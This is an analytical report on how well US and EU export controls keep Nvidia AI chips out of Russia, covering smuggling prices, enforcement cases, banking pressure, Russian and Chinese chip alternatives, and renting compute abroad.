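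Interest rates strongly affect what a cloud must charge. Kossek and Stewart note that inflation had pushed the Russian central bank's rate above 15% by August 2024. A cloud that borrows at 16% needs $1.89 an hour to pay for the same server over four years, while one that borrows at 5% needs $1.49. A Russian cloud could therefore charge about 27% more than a foreign one even if both paid the same for their chips. Treating the whole difference as a smuggler's premium would wrongly attribute the effect of Russian interest rates to export controls.

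A small difference would be just as ambiguous. Russian companies that can rent H100s in Kazakhstan or the UAE will not pay a Moscow cloud much more than the foreign rate. If foreign clouds don't check their customers, rental prices in Russia could therefore stay low even after smuggling became difficult.

### How heavy a tax

A buyer with a fixed budget gets 20% fewer chips at a mark-up of 25%, 42% fewer at 72%, and 75% fewer at 300%. The controls have clearly made machine tools and bearings much more expensive. For Western brands in general, Chupilkin and colleagues found a moderate mark-up of 20–25%. It had stopped rising by the middle of 2023, which one would not expect if enforcement had been tightening.

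The only reasonably solid price for AI servers is Shreya's, which implies a mark-up of between zero and 30% at the border. TAdviser estimates that Russian companies spent $750 million on accelerators in 2025. A 30% mark-up would have reduced the number of servers that money could buy by about 870, from 3,750, and an 8% mark-up would have reduced it by about 240, from 3,125. The larger loss would have been substantial, but either way Russia would still have had thousands of servers.

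This estimate's weakness is its age. It rests on five months of sales by a single trader on a route that has since closed, and Russian buyers now want servers built around the B300. Researchers could ask the resellers who advertise those servers on Telegram to quote a price to a Russian company and to one in Singapore in the same week. The difference would measure the mark-up better than most customs data.

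## Enforcement cases and the duty to check buyers

Shreya could sell servers to Russia for little more than the normal price partly because it ran so little risk. A trader runs more risk if its supplier has to ask where the goods are going, or if its bank or local prosecutor has a reason to care.

### What a seller has to find out

Before shipping an H100 server, an exporter under US law works out whether the sale needs a licence, which depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer. It also checks everyone in the deal against the government's lists of restricted parties. If the sale needs no licence and no name matches, the exporter may ship unless it has "knowledge" that the goods will end up somewhere forbidden.

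Being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company ignored what it saw or deliberately avoided asking. BIS also publishes a list of warning signs, or "red flags", such as a freight company named as the final destination, or a product that does not suit the buyer's business, like sophisticated computers ordered by a small bakery. In May 2025 BIS added signs for AI chips, including a customer whose data centre lacks the infrastructure to run them. An exporter who sees a red flag is supposed to clear it up before shipping.

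BIS can fine a company even if it broke the rules by mistake. The maximum fine is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the deal, whichever is larger. Only wilful violations can lead to prison, for up to 20 years.

BIS can also check buyers itself. Its officers visit companies abroad, either before it grants a licence or after delivery to check that the goods are at the declared location. If a foreign government delays a visit for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which removes its access to licence exceptions. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the stricter Entity List. But in 2024 a sale of H100s to India or Malaysia needed no licence, so BIS would have had to identify the sale itself, without an application to prompt a visit.

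In addition to its "no re-export to Russia" clause, the EU has required exporters of high priority goods since 26 December 2024 to assess the risk that their goods will reach Russia, document the assessment and act on it. They must also ensure that the foreign subsidiaries they control do the same. A 2024 directive requires member states to make serious negligence with dual-use goods a crime. Until then, the penalty for the same sale could range from a modest fine to prison, depending on the EU country.

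### Where the duty stops

EU and US export controls both focus mainly on the first buyer. A European distributor must vet a dealer in Dubai and make him promise not to supply Russia, but it has no control over the Hong Kong trader who buys the server next and sends it to Moscow. US law still applies after the resale, but Hong Kong will not punish the trader for breaking it.

A lawsuit in Texas tests this limit. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Ukrainian civilians are suing Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser over Russian strikes with missiles and drones that contained American parts. The plaintiffs argue that the companies had a duty to keep their products out of the wrong hands. The companies asked the judge to dismiss the case because they did not make the sales themselves. A win for the Ukrainians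 would give manufacturers a financial reason to find out where their products go after the second and third sale.

### An order that a supplier stopped

Gerut's main case concerns chips for China, but the method would also work for Russia. Prosecutors allege that from May 2023 three men tried to buy servers containing A100s, H100s and A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. In a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership", they discussed Chinese prices and how to convince suppliers that the servers were for Thailand. When one of them drafted a pitch to possible partners in March 2024, another replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA."

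In October 2023 one of the men ordered 750 servers for $170 million, and 600 of them needed a licence to go to China. A company's compliance checks stopped that order and a second attempt to buy 500 servers. The first order was more than half as large as everything Shreya sent to Russia. The authorities took all three men into custody in March 2026, nearly two and a half years after the first order.

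Prosecutors say that a Florida group used a fake property company in Tampa to send 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two other shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. The 400 A100s are equivalent to about 126 H100s, roughly the computing power of sixteen of Shreya's 1,111 servers.

In the largest American case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March 2026 with running a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. The alleged scheme was worth about eight times Shreya's sales. He has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro is not a defendant. If the charges are true, the duty to check buyers did little good because the person evading it worked for the seller.

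### The cases that concern Russia

The table sets out some of the main cases, most of which involve ordinary electronics.

| Case | Goods | Route | Outcome so far | AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shreya, India | 1,111 Dell servers, $300 million | Malaysia and India | US sanctions, October 2024 | Yes |
| Luminor, Finland | Nvidia microchips, at least one delivery | Finland to St Petersburg | Chief executive charged with breaking sanctions; he denies it | Possibly; model unknown |
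| Family company, eastern Finland | Semiconductors, processors and connectors, €2.7 million | Other EU countries, Hong Kong, or directly to Russia | Customs investigation into an aggravated sanctions offence | No sign of any |
| Two Brooklyn companies, US | Electronic components, about $7 million | Türkiye, Hong Kong, India, China and the UAE | Guilty pleas; prison terms of up to 40 months | No |
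| Russian trader in Hong Kong, US prosecution | Tiny displays for rifle scopes and night vision, $1.6 million | Hong Kong | Three years in prison, July 2024 | No |
| Russian-German trader, US prosecution | Microelectronics, about $225,000 | Third countries | Arrest in Cyprus, then a prisoner exchange in April 2025 | No |
| Businessman in Germany | Parts for Orlan-10 drones | Partly through other countries | Almost seven years in prison, July 2024 | No |

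The Luminor case is the only criminal case here that may involve AI chips. Press accounts of Yle's investigation mention the charge and the Nvidia delivery together but do not say that the charge is about that delivery. The one case that certainly involves AI chips ended in a sanctions listing instead of a trial.

The four criminal cases with a stated value add up to about $12 million. In 2023, Russia imported roughly $200 million worth of the most critical integrated circuits every month, according to Russian customs records, so the four cases equal less than two days of those imports.

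Finland, which has a long border with Russia, has opened more than 900 pre-trial investigations into illegal exports of sanctioned goods since 2022, compared with a few a year before the war, according to Odessa Journal's *Goods from Finland are reaching Russia despite sanctions and border closures*. The cases involve all kinds of goods. *Finland*, a running account of such cases by the law firm Duane Morris, includes one in which an exporter allegedly declared 135 trucks as bound for Kazakhstan and Türkiye but left them in Russia.

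The €2.7 million electronics case resembles BIS's bakery example. Helsinki Times reports that the company had worked in wooden art and tourism and had exported nothing before the war. The suspects are a father and son, and Duane Morris notes that the son was serving in the Russian army. A supplier who looked up the company's history would have had good reason to refuse the order, but a shop that sells a few processors at a time may never check. According to Finnish Customs, another company in eastern Finland, which ran a customs warehouse, allegedly sent electronics to Russia that customers had bought from international online stores.

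A forwarding company near Helsinki traded mainly with Russia until spring 2022 and then sent most of its exports to countries around Russia, according to Finnish Customs' *A company in the Helsinki region has delivered sanctioned products to Russia*. The US and EU sanctioned one of its important customers only after the early sales, so checking the customer's name against their sanctions lists at the time would have found nothing.

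Some evidence suggests that pressure in Finland worked. Of the 20 or so Finnish suppliers that Yle identified in early 2024, four faced criminal cases, and the United States had sanctioned two more Finnish companies, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel. The suppliers' combined income doubled in 2022, but sanctions cut their deliveries significantly in 2023. Finland closed its land border with Russia only at the end of that year, so the closure explains little of the fall. Finnish records cannot show whether Russia went without the goods or bought them from someone in Türkiye instead.

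### Blacklisting a company that has already left

Exporters need a licence to send American goods to a company on BIS's Entity List. The Treasury's list freezes a company's assets in the United States and bars Americans from dealing with it. The EU can freeze a listed company's assets or tighten the export rules for it.

NEWSru.co.il's *Yle* (2026) reports that about 80 of the 300 or so firms in Yle's data are under American or European sanctions, and that most of the 300 made only one delivery. Blacklisting can explain only part of this pattern. More than 150 firms made a single delivery, but only about 80 are sanctioned, so at least 70 stopped after one delivery, or changed their names, without being listed.

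How many deliveries a blacklist prevents depends on which firms it catches. Suppose that without a blacklist, 200 of the 300 firms would deliver once and the other 100 would deliver six times each, for a total of 800 deliveries. Regulators blacklist 80 firms, catching repeat sellers after their third delivery and one-time sellers after their only one. If they pick firms at random, they catch about 27 repeat sellers and prevent about 80 deliveries, or 10% of the total. If all 80 are repeat sellers, they prevent 240, or 30%. Both figures are too high if customers find another seller.

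A listing could still put off a seller who fears it in advance. A trader who weighs only the money will refuse the deal if

chance of a listing × cost of a listing > profit from the deal

The average seller in Yle's data supplied about €330,000 worth of goods, which would earn it €66,000 at a 20% profit margin. With a 27% chance of being listed (80 out of 300), a listing would have to cost the seller about €250,000 to make the deal unprofitable on average. An established distributor would lose much more than that because it would lose its American and European suppliers, while a shell company with no assets would only have to pay to register a new company.

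So blacklists should work best on firms that have something to lose, and they may be more useful than the single deliveries Yle reported suggest. A firm that sent Nvidia products once might have sent ordinary microchips fifty times, and a listing would disrupt that trade too.

Regulators have tried to counter the use of disposable companies. In June 2024 BIS put eight Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List because so many shell companies had registered there. Anyone using one of those addresses now faces the same licence requirement, whatever the company is called. BIS also writes privately to American suppliers to name customers it considers risky, which is faster than adding them to a public list. Both measures help only if sellers check the address or read the letter. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has urged Nvidia to tighten its control over sales, according to the Ukrainian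 news site Irta-fax's *російські компанії придбали продукцію Nvidia на понад €100 млн попри санкції* (2026).

### Pressure on banks

Even a company that sells to Russia only once needs a bank to receive payment. Most banks with foreign business hold accounts at American banks to settle dollar payments, and losing those accounts would cost them far more than they earn from Russian trade. On 22 December 2023 President Biden authorised the Treasury to cut off foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry, whether or not they knew whom they were serving. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of that industry to cover almost everyone it had blocked under its main Russia sanctions, including Sberbank.

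Banks reacted long before the Treasury punished any of them. Banks in China, Türkiye and the UAE delayed or refused payments from Russia, and some closed Russian customers' accounts. Türkiye's exports to Russia in the first quarter of 2024 were about a third lower than a year earlier. China's exports to Russia fell by about 16% in March 2024, after growing strongly in 2023. These figures cover all goods, including civilian goods such as fruit and cars. The threat was powerful, but it also affected harmless trade, because a bank that can't tell a harmless payment from a risky one will often refuse both.

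The effect lasted only a few months in China. Chinese exports to Russia were growing again by the second half of 2024, and the total for the year was about 4% above 2023. Russian importers had switched to small regional Chinese banks with little American business to lose, and to agents who paid the supplier from a third country for a fee. Türkiye's exports stayed lower for the rest of the year. The UAE publishes too little trade data to show what happened to its electronics exports.

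The closest evidence on AI servers is the collapse of India's exports to Russia in September 2024, after the United States warned Indian banks. It blacklisted Shreya only at the end of October, too late to have caused the fall, so the warning looks like the better explanation. But Shreya may have finished delivering a large order.

The threat also has to stay believable. In January 2025, more than a year after Biden's order, the Treasury blacklisted Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan, which it accused of helping Promsvyazbank, the Russian defence industry's bank, evade sanctions. That July the EU sanctioned two small Chinese banks, and China retaliated against two Lithuanian banks. Large Chinese banks matter far more to Russian trade, but cutting one off from the dollar would also hurt many Western companies, as the bankers presumably know.

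### The shortage of November 2026

The most recent possible case of deterrence is the interruption in H100 and H200 supplies that Gamers Nexus described. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary, Chinese intermediaries ran short on the day the scandal over Jensen Huang became public. The scandal couldn't have used up their stocks within a day, so if they did run short then, supplies must already have been tightening.

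By June 2026, the price of five-year-old A100 servers on the Chinese black market had tripled to as much as $82,000, after a crackdown on smuggling and a freeze at customs (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). Some buyers were turning to gaming cards instead. Russian buyers who depend on Chinese traders were presumably paying more too, so the modest mark-up on Shreya's servers is probably out of date.

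Nvidia then made legal sales to China less likely. ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026) reported that on 17 November Nvidia's acting head, Colette Kress, said the company no longer intended to sell H200s in China, and that the company announced a committee to oversee export compliance. Both steps came after the shortage began, as did BIS's new licence rule for Malaysia and its neighbours, so none of the three could have caused it. If Nvidia keeps to its decision not to sell, the H200 licences Washington now offers for China will do little to ease prices in Russia.

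The shortage either ended quickly or did not reach newer chips. By 26 November dealers were reportedly offering thousands of B300s for resale, and one of them, GPU Mart, attributed the surge in sales to the new American rule, according to Stan (2026) in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. A vendor in Shenzhen told a newspaper that he also sells to Russians and Iranians, whereas the American company in Gamers Nexus's account had refused to sell because it feared prosecution.

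### Staff, money and what prosecutors miss

BIS has more money than it did when its analysts relied on Google searches and spreadsheets. Gerut reports that Congress gave it an extra $44 million, on top of a budget that had been about $191 million, and provided for officers in Taiwan and Finland. For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, about twice the current workforce.

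Most of this effort is aimed at China. In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over technology smuggled to China, almost as much as its budget request. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, accounted for $252 million of that, over machines it had shipped through a Korean subsidiary. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in such cases, told Gerut that anything connected with China is the top priority. He expects BIS to place agents in Türkiye and the UAE, where they could also help with Russian cases. Russia may gain little from this focus on China, since so many of its chips now come through Chinese traders.

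More staff will not help BIS if it is reluctant to pursue Nvidia's large customers. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips to China, had bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce Department officials on the case, and that the Justice Department later took it over. That does not prove the contact influenced anyone. But BIS is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports, and critics have long thought that the two jobs conflict.

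The small number of Russian cases is weak evidence that few chips get through, because prosecutors count only the smuggling they catch. Smuggling to China suggests how much they might miss. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled there by the end of 2025, with a range up to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, about 45% of the median estimate and 19% of the highest.

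If the same were true of Russia, the 8,000 H100s in Shreya's confirmed shipments would imply a total of about 18,000, or up to about 43,000. This is a guess, because nobody knows whether investigators detect a larger share of the Russian trade than of the Chinese one. They may well detect less of the Russian trade now that Moscow has removed the relevant goods from its customs data. Prosecutions will not reveal the missing shipments soon either. Rybicki says most investigations take years, so a server that reached Moscow in 2026 might not appear in an indictment until the end of the decade.

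## Russian and Chinese chips as substitutes

If enforcement ever made Nvidia's chips impossible to get, Russian companies would have to use chips made in Russia or China. Russian factories cannot make competitive AI chips and almost certainly won't this decade. Chinese factories can make usable ones, but not enough to supply China's own companies.

### What Russian factories can make

Chipmakers name their manufacturing processes in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means smaller transistors. TSMC makes the H100 on a 5 nm-class process. Mikron, in Zelenograd near Moscow, is the only Russian company that mass-produces chips at 90 nm, according to the *About the company* page of its parent, Element Group. Mikron's products include chips for bank cards, transport tickets and cars.

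Mikron licensed its 90 nm process from STMicroelectronics, a French-Italian chipmaker, in 2010. Its first 90 nm product to reach customers was a memory chip, shown under a microscope in ZeptoBars' *Mikron 1663RU1* (2015). Mikron and STMicroelectronics also agreed in 2011 to make 65 nm chips, but their cooperation stopped in 2014 after the first sanctions over Crimea, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Leap into past* (2024). Russia now plans to mass-produce 65 nm chips by 2028, about two decades after Intel and AMD did.

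Transistor size matters because a chip can only be so big. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on about 814 square millimetres, which is close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. In 2008, Nvidia's best 65 nm graphics chip had 1.4 billion transistors on 576 square millimetres. At that density, a chip the size of the H100 would hold about 2 billion, so it would take about 40 such chips to match the H100's transistor count, or about 70 at 90 nm.

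Even 40 such chips would be a poor replacement. Older transistors use more energy each time they switch. Nvidia's 2008 chip did about 4 billion operations per second per watt, and the H100 does about 96 billion on numbers of the same length. A modern 65 nm design could narrow the gap by dropping the graphics circuits and using shorter numbers, but it would still have a fortieth of the H100's transistors. The chips would also spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. The H100 relies on stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, and no Russian company makes that memory.

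### Plans for Russian chipmaking machines

To print smaller transistors, a factory needs better lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto silicon with light. The Russian government plans to spend $2.54 billion by 2030 so that Russia can supply 70% of its own chipmaking tools and materials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia to spend $2.54 billion on its own chipmaking tools industry*. The government wanted lithography machines for 350 nm and 130 nm chips by the end of 2026.

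Russia will probably get one of the two on time. www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (April 2026) reported that the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center had started selling a 350 nm lithography machine and plans to start producing a 130 nm one in 2027. The leading chipmakers were using 350 nm processes in the mid-1990s.

Russia's targets for chips are far more ambitious than its targets for lithography machines. Shilov reports in *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool* that a government roadmap called for 90 nm production by the end of 2025, 28 nm by 2027 and 14 nm by 2030. bne IntelliNews' *Russia revs up microchip production* dates the 28 nm target to 2028. The most advanced Russian lithography planned for 2030 is 65 nm, so a factory could meet the 14 nm target only with foreign machines, which ASML is not allowed to sell to Russia.

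Russia's domestic chipmaking, which is supposed to free the country from smuggled chips, reportedly already depends on smuggled lithography machines. Tom's Hardware's *Russia on track to manufacture 28nm chips in domestic fabs by 2030* describes a trade in ASML's older PAS 5500 series and its spare parts. The best models in that series can print at 90 nm and below.

The industry is also short of money. Angstrem, another Zelenograd chipmaker and a key supplier to the Defence Ministry, had its profit from sales fall from 846 million roubles in 2024 to 16.5 million (about $224,000) in 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* (2026). It lost 207 million roubles overall in 2025.

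### Russian designs without a factory

Russia has capable chip designers. Before 2022, MCST designed the Elbrus processors and Baikal Electronics designed the Baikal line, and TSMC made both in Taiwan. TSMC stopped shipments after the invasion. In June 2022 Taiwan banned exports to Russia of chips running faster than 25 megahertz, roughly the speed of a personal computer's processor in the late 1980s.

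More than 300,000 finished or half-finished processors were stuck in Taiwan, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, and Baikal froze its server processor. Moving a design to another manufacturer means redoing most of it. The Russian government looked into using two Chinese manufacturers, SMIC and Hua Hong, but they were unwilling because they feared secondary sanctions, which the US imposes on foreign firms that deal with sanctioned ones. This is one of the clearest successes of the controls, because manufacturing services can't be smuggled and a manufacturer knows whose chip it is making.

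Elbrus and Baikal are general-purpose processors, but Russian AI accelerators have the same problem. NTC Module, IVA Technologies, LinQ and others have designed them. Module's NM6408 has a peak speed of 512 billion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, about 130 times slower than an H100 at the same precision. It was designed for a 28 nm process, which no Russian factory has. Such chips can recognise objects in a camera feed, but they can't train a large language model in any reasonable time.

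Sberbank, which develops GigaChat, has tried to solve the problem by investing in Russian chipmaking. In January 2026 it paid 27 billion roubles (about $356 million) for 41.9% of Element, the group that owns Mikron. Most of the shares came from the investment group Sistema, and the state corporation Rostec kept its 41.66%, according to Interfax's *Sber buys 41.9% of Element Group for 27 bln rubles* (2026). Sberbank raised its stake to 49.8% that summer. The company it used for the purchase has since become the United Microelectronics Company, which the government wants to use to bring the country's chip factories together.

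The purchase price puts the value of the whole of Element at about 64 billion roubles, roughly what TAdviser estimates Russian companies spent on AI accelerators in 2025. Element makes more than half of Russia's electronic components, but its factories mostly serve defence and industry, so for AI the purchase is at best a very long-term investment.

Sberbank is also developing a chip that does arithmetic with light, which the bank hopes will use less energy. A prototype shown on 28 November 2026 can do more than a trillion operations per second, according to Kommersant's *«Сбер» разработал собственный чип для ИИ-вычислений* (2026), or about a thousandth of an H100's speed at 16 bits. A slow prototype can still show that the idea works, but GigaChat cannot run on this one.

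### Huawei's Ascend chips

German Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, once told Russian lawmakers that graphics cards were probably the most critical hardware the bank depended on, and that he hoped Chinese production would eventually solve the problem (Marrow, *Russia’s Sberbank CEO names graphics cards as trickiest hardware to replace*). In May 2026, during Vladimir Putin's visit to China, Gref said he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. He didn't say which ones (Bryanski, 2026, *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model*), but the most advanced Chinese chip is Huawei's Ascend 950.

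Huawei designed two versions of the chip because running a language model involves two kinds of work. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one word (or part of a word) at a time, reading the model's parameters from memory again for each one. If the parameters fill 100 gigabytes, a chip that reads 1.6 terabytes per second can read them all 16 times a second, and one that reads 4 terabytes per second can do so 40 times.

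The 950PR has the slower memory and is for reading prompts. The 950DT is for writing answers and for training, and Huawei planned to ship it in the last quarter of 2026. The table compares them with Nvidia's chips, converting speeds to H100 equivalents by total processing performance.

| Chip | Speed, in H100s | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 80 | 3.4 |
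| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 144 | 4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 3.4 | 288 | 8 |

Some reports rate Huawei's 950PR more highly. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* places it between the H100 and the H200 for running models. The ratings probably differ because they are based on different numerical precision. The 950PR performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so it processes them as 8-bit numbers at about the same speed. The two chips are therefore roughly equal for a model that tolerates 4-bit arithmetic, and the H100 is twice as fast for one that does not.

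Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascends, but it draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The extra power draw is a drawback for Russian banks, since Sberbank and T-Bank have both complained about a shortage of sites for data centres. The Russia Program reports that finding land for a 60-megawatt facility in Moscow or St Petersburg can take up to three years.

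### Why Chinese buyers come first

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. Fast memory is the main bottleneck. Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out this year, and Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to produce their own.

Russia would need only a small share of this. At $20,000 per chip, Epoch AI's guess for the price of the 950DT, the $750 million that Russian companies spent on accelerators in 2025 would buy about 37,500 Ascends, or 2.5% of Huawei's output. But ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has ordered $5.6 billion worth of the 950PR, and Alibaba and Tencent want them too. SMIC, which makes the processors, throws many of them away as defective, and each takes about eight months to make. Huawei has little reason to put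 a Russian bank ahead of its biggest customers at home, especially when Beijing has a strong interest in Chinese AI companies being served first.

Half a year after Gref's remarks, no large Sberbank order had become public. *Россия ищет замену Nvidia*, published by the Russian technology site CNews on 16 November 2026, still described a "microchip hunger" among Russian companies and reviewed Chinese alternatives. Nvidia's decision the next day not to sell H200s in China probably pushed Russian buyers further back in the queue for Ascends, because Chinese companies that had been waiting for H200s now need Ascends instead.

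VTB, another big state-controlled bank, has got further. It began installing Chinese GPUs in March 2026 for image recognition, speech and text, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips*. A VTB executive said the GPUs needed few changes to the bank's systems. VTB has not disclosed their brand or number, so the scale of the deployment is unknown.

### What Russians still buy

Nvidia cards made up around 84% of the accelerators sold in Russia in 2025, counted by number of cards, according to TAdviser figures in Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own*. The remaining 16% or so covers all other products, including those from AMD, Intel, China and Russia, so China's share was probably well below 16%.

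Chinese chips have a much larger market share in China than in Russia. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the accelerators sold in China in 2025 and Nvidia supplied 55%, according to BTW Media's *China chipmakers take 41% domestic AI accelerator market*. The Russian and Chinese figures may not cover the same kinds of card, but they suggest that Russia depends on Nvidia more than China does, even though Russia can't legally buy any Nvidia accelerators.

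The share of cards sold is a poor guide to the share of computing power, though. The best-selling card in Russia was the RTX 4060, a gaming card that cost about $300 at launch. It has 8 gigabytes of memory and about 6% of an H100's speed. In an extreme case, if 84 of every 100 cards were RTX 4060s and the other 16 were Ascend 950s, the Nvidia cards would provide about 5 H100-equivalents and the Chinese cards 8. The real mix must include some H100s and H200s, which would raise Nvidia's share of the computing power.

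Suppliers are also still planning to use Nvidia chips. In February 2026 the Russian server maker Yadro announced that one of its servers could run four H200s, according to www1.ru (2026). Yadro probably would not have tested and advertised this setup unless it expected customers to be able to get the chips.

### The cost of leaving CUDA

Nvidia dominates partly because of its software. AI developers mostly write in general tools such as PyTorch, which pass the heavy arithmetic to CUDA, Nvidia's own programming platform. Engineers have spent almost two decades tuning CUDA's libraries to run efficiently on Nvidia's chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature, so Huawei's Ascend chips usually fall further short of their peak speed than Nvidia's do.

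Chinese chips are better substitutes for Nvidia's when running finished models than when training new ones. A finished model repeats the same few kinds of calculation, so once somebody has adapted it to Huawei's chips, everyone else can use the result. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and developers keep trying new calculations that nobody has yet optimized for the hardware. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. An engineer who knows Russian supercomputers told T-invariant that fitting Chinese GPUs into a bank's existing processes is feasible, but creating your own models on them is much harder.

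Switching also costs small buyers more per chip. Suppose moving a company's software takes 20 engineers a year, at $60,000 each, or $1.2 million. That is $120 per chip for a bank with 10,000 chips, but $12,000 per chip for a company with 100, more than half the price of an Ascend. Sberbank and VTB can therefore afford to switch long before the small firms that buy RTX 4060s, and one decision by a big bank could move a lot of computing power to substitutes without changing the card count much.

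### Do the controls push Russia towards China?

Nvidia's Huang has warned that restricting American suppliers helps Huawei. Allen Maggard, an analyst at C4ADS, told Tom's Hardware that economic restrictions are pushing Russia towards Chinese computing, mostly because of cost. He thinks the defence industry can still afford Western chips for individual weapons, but the civilian technology sector can't afford enough of them to expand.

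Russia does seem to be shifting toward Chinese technology, but the documented shift in accelerators is small: no more than 16% of sales in 2025, an installation of unknown size at one bank, and another bank's hopes. The shift in software is better documented. In a 2024 survey by K2 Cyber Security, a Russian firm, 30% of companies said that replacing imports had in practice meant switching from Western to Chinese software. On Yandex's cloud platform for businesses, Chinese models handled about 35% of the text in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Chip controls do little to explain the 35% figure, because those models run well on Nvidia cards.

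Leaks in the export controls have probably slowed Russia's move to Chinese chips. As long as a Russian company can get an H100 for a modest premium, it has little reason to rewrite its software for a slower chip. If the United States closed the routes through Hong Kong and Malaysia, demand for Ascends would rise, and Huang's warning would become more plausible. The added demand would still matter little to Huawei, which can already sell everything it makes and expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. Russia's entire accelerator market in 2025 was worth about 6% of that revenue.

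The Russia Program is more concerned about influence than about sales. It argues that Washington had leverage over Moscow in 2022 because it could cut off the American technology that Russian companies ran on, and that this leverage will disappear if they rebuild on Chinese technology. It wants the United States to release open AI models, promise Russian civilian developers predictable access to them, and keep the limits on military technology.

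But Washington has already used that leverage. Microsoft, Oracle, Dell and Nvidia have left Russia, and after 2022 Russian companies will not easily trust a promise of predictable access. Washington can still make Nvidia's chips scarcer and more expensive, and that power does shrink with every customer who moves to Huawei.

The United States also has some influence over Russia's Chinese suppliers. SMIC and Hua Hong turned down the Elbrus and Baikal designs because they feared Washington's response, even though Beijing had imposed no sanctions on Russia. This influence could fade as Chinese chipmakers rely less on American customers, banks and equipment. Beijing would then decide how many AI chips Russia gets. Maggard expects the Kremlin to resist depending on China and to try to build a technology bloc with it as a partner, but he thinks the relationship will probably favour China. Gref's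 wait for chips suggests that the relationship already favours China.

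## Renting compute abroad and customer checks by cloud providers

A Russian company can use an H100 without importing one. Cloud providers rent out chips by the hour, and the customer needs only an internet connection and a way to pay. The company can upload its data and code to a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, and download the trained model when training is done. No server enters Russia, so customs officers have no shipment to seize and journalists have no import record to buy.

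Renting suits a customer who needs many chips for a short time. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, renting 760 of them for 90 days costs about $3.3 million. Buying the same number, in 95 servers, would have cost about $25 million at the price Shreya charged.

### The clouds inside Russia

Amazon, Google and Microsoft stopped taking new cloud customers in Russia in March 2022 but kept serving many existing ones. Two years later, the Russian software distributor Softline told its clients that Microsoft would soon cut off their access to dozens of cloud products. By then the EU had banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to Russian companies, and the grace period for existing contracts ended on 20 March 2024, according to the European Commission's guidance on the ban, *Provision of Services* (2026).

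Many customers moved to Yandex Cloud, Cloud.ru, Selectel and other Russian providers. Yandex already had about 3,800 A100s, equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s, in the three supercomputers it entered in the Top500 ranking in November 2021. Any H100s the Russian clouds have added since then must have come through middlemen.

A domestic cloud gets more use out of each smuggled server. If a provider rents out an eight-chip server one chip at a time, in four-hour slots, it can serve 48 customers a day, and none of them has to buy chips through a foreign trader. Renting also hides the final users, because a customs record may name the company that imported the server, but only the cloud provider knows who used it.

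A domestic cloud probably can't supply a thousand H100s at once to an outside customer, because Sberbank and Yandex, which own much of the Russian capacity, need it for GigaChat and YandexGPT. A company that wants to train its own large model therefore has the best reason to rent abroad.

### Looking for Russian tenants abroad

Nebius is the most obvious cloud provider to examine. Kiselev cited it as an example of what Russian talent can do elsewhere. In July 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold its Russian businesses to a group of Russian investors. The parent kept the foreign businesses, including a data centre in Mäntsälä, Finland, and renamed itself Nebius. There is no public evidence that Nebius rents chips to Russian customers. It would also risk a lot by doing so, since its business depends on Nvidia's chips and American customers.

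Renting compute abroad is well documented for Chinese companies. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to an Indonesian data centre that was to serve a Shanghai company, INF Tech. No comparable case has surfaced of a Russian company renting compute in China, Central Asia, Armenia or the Gulf.

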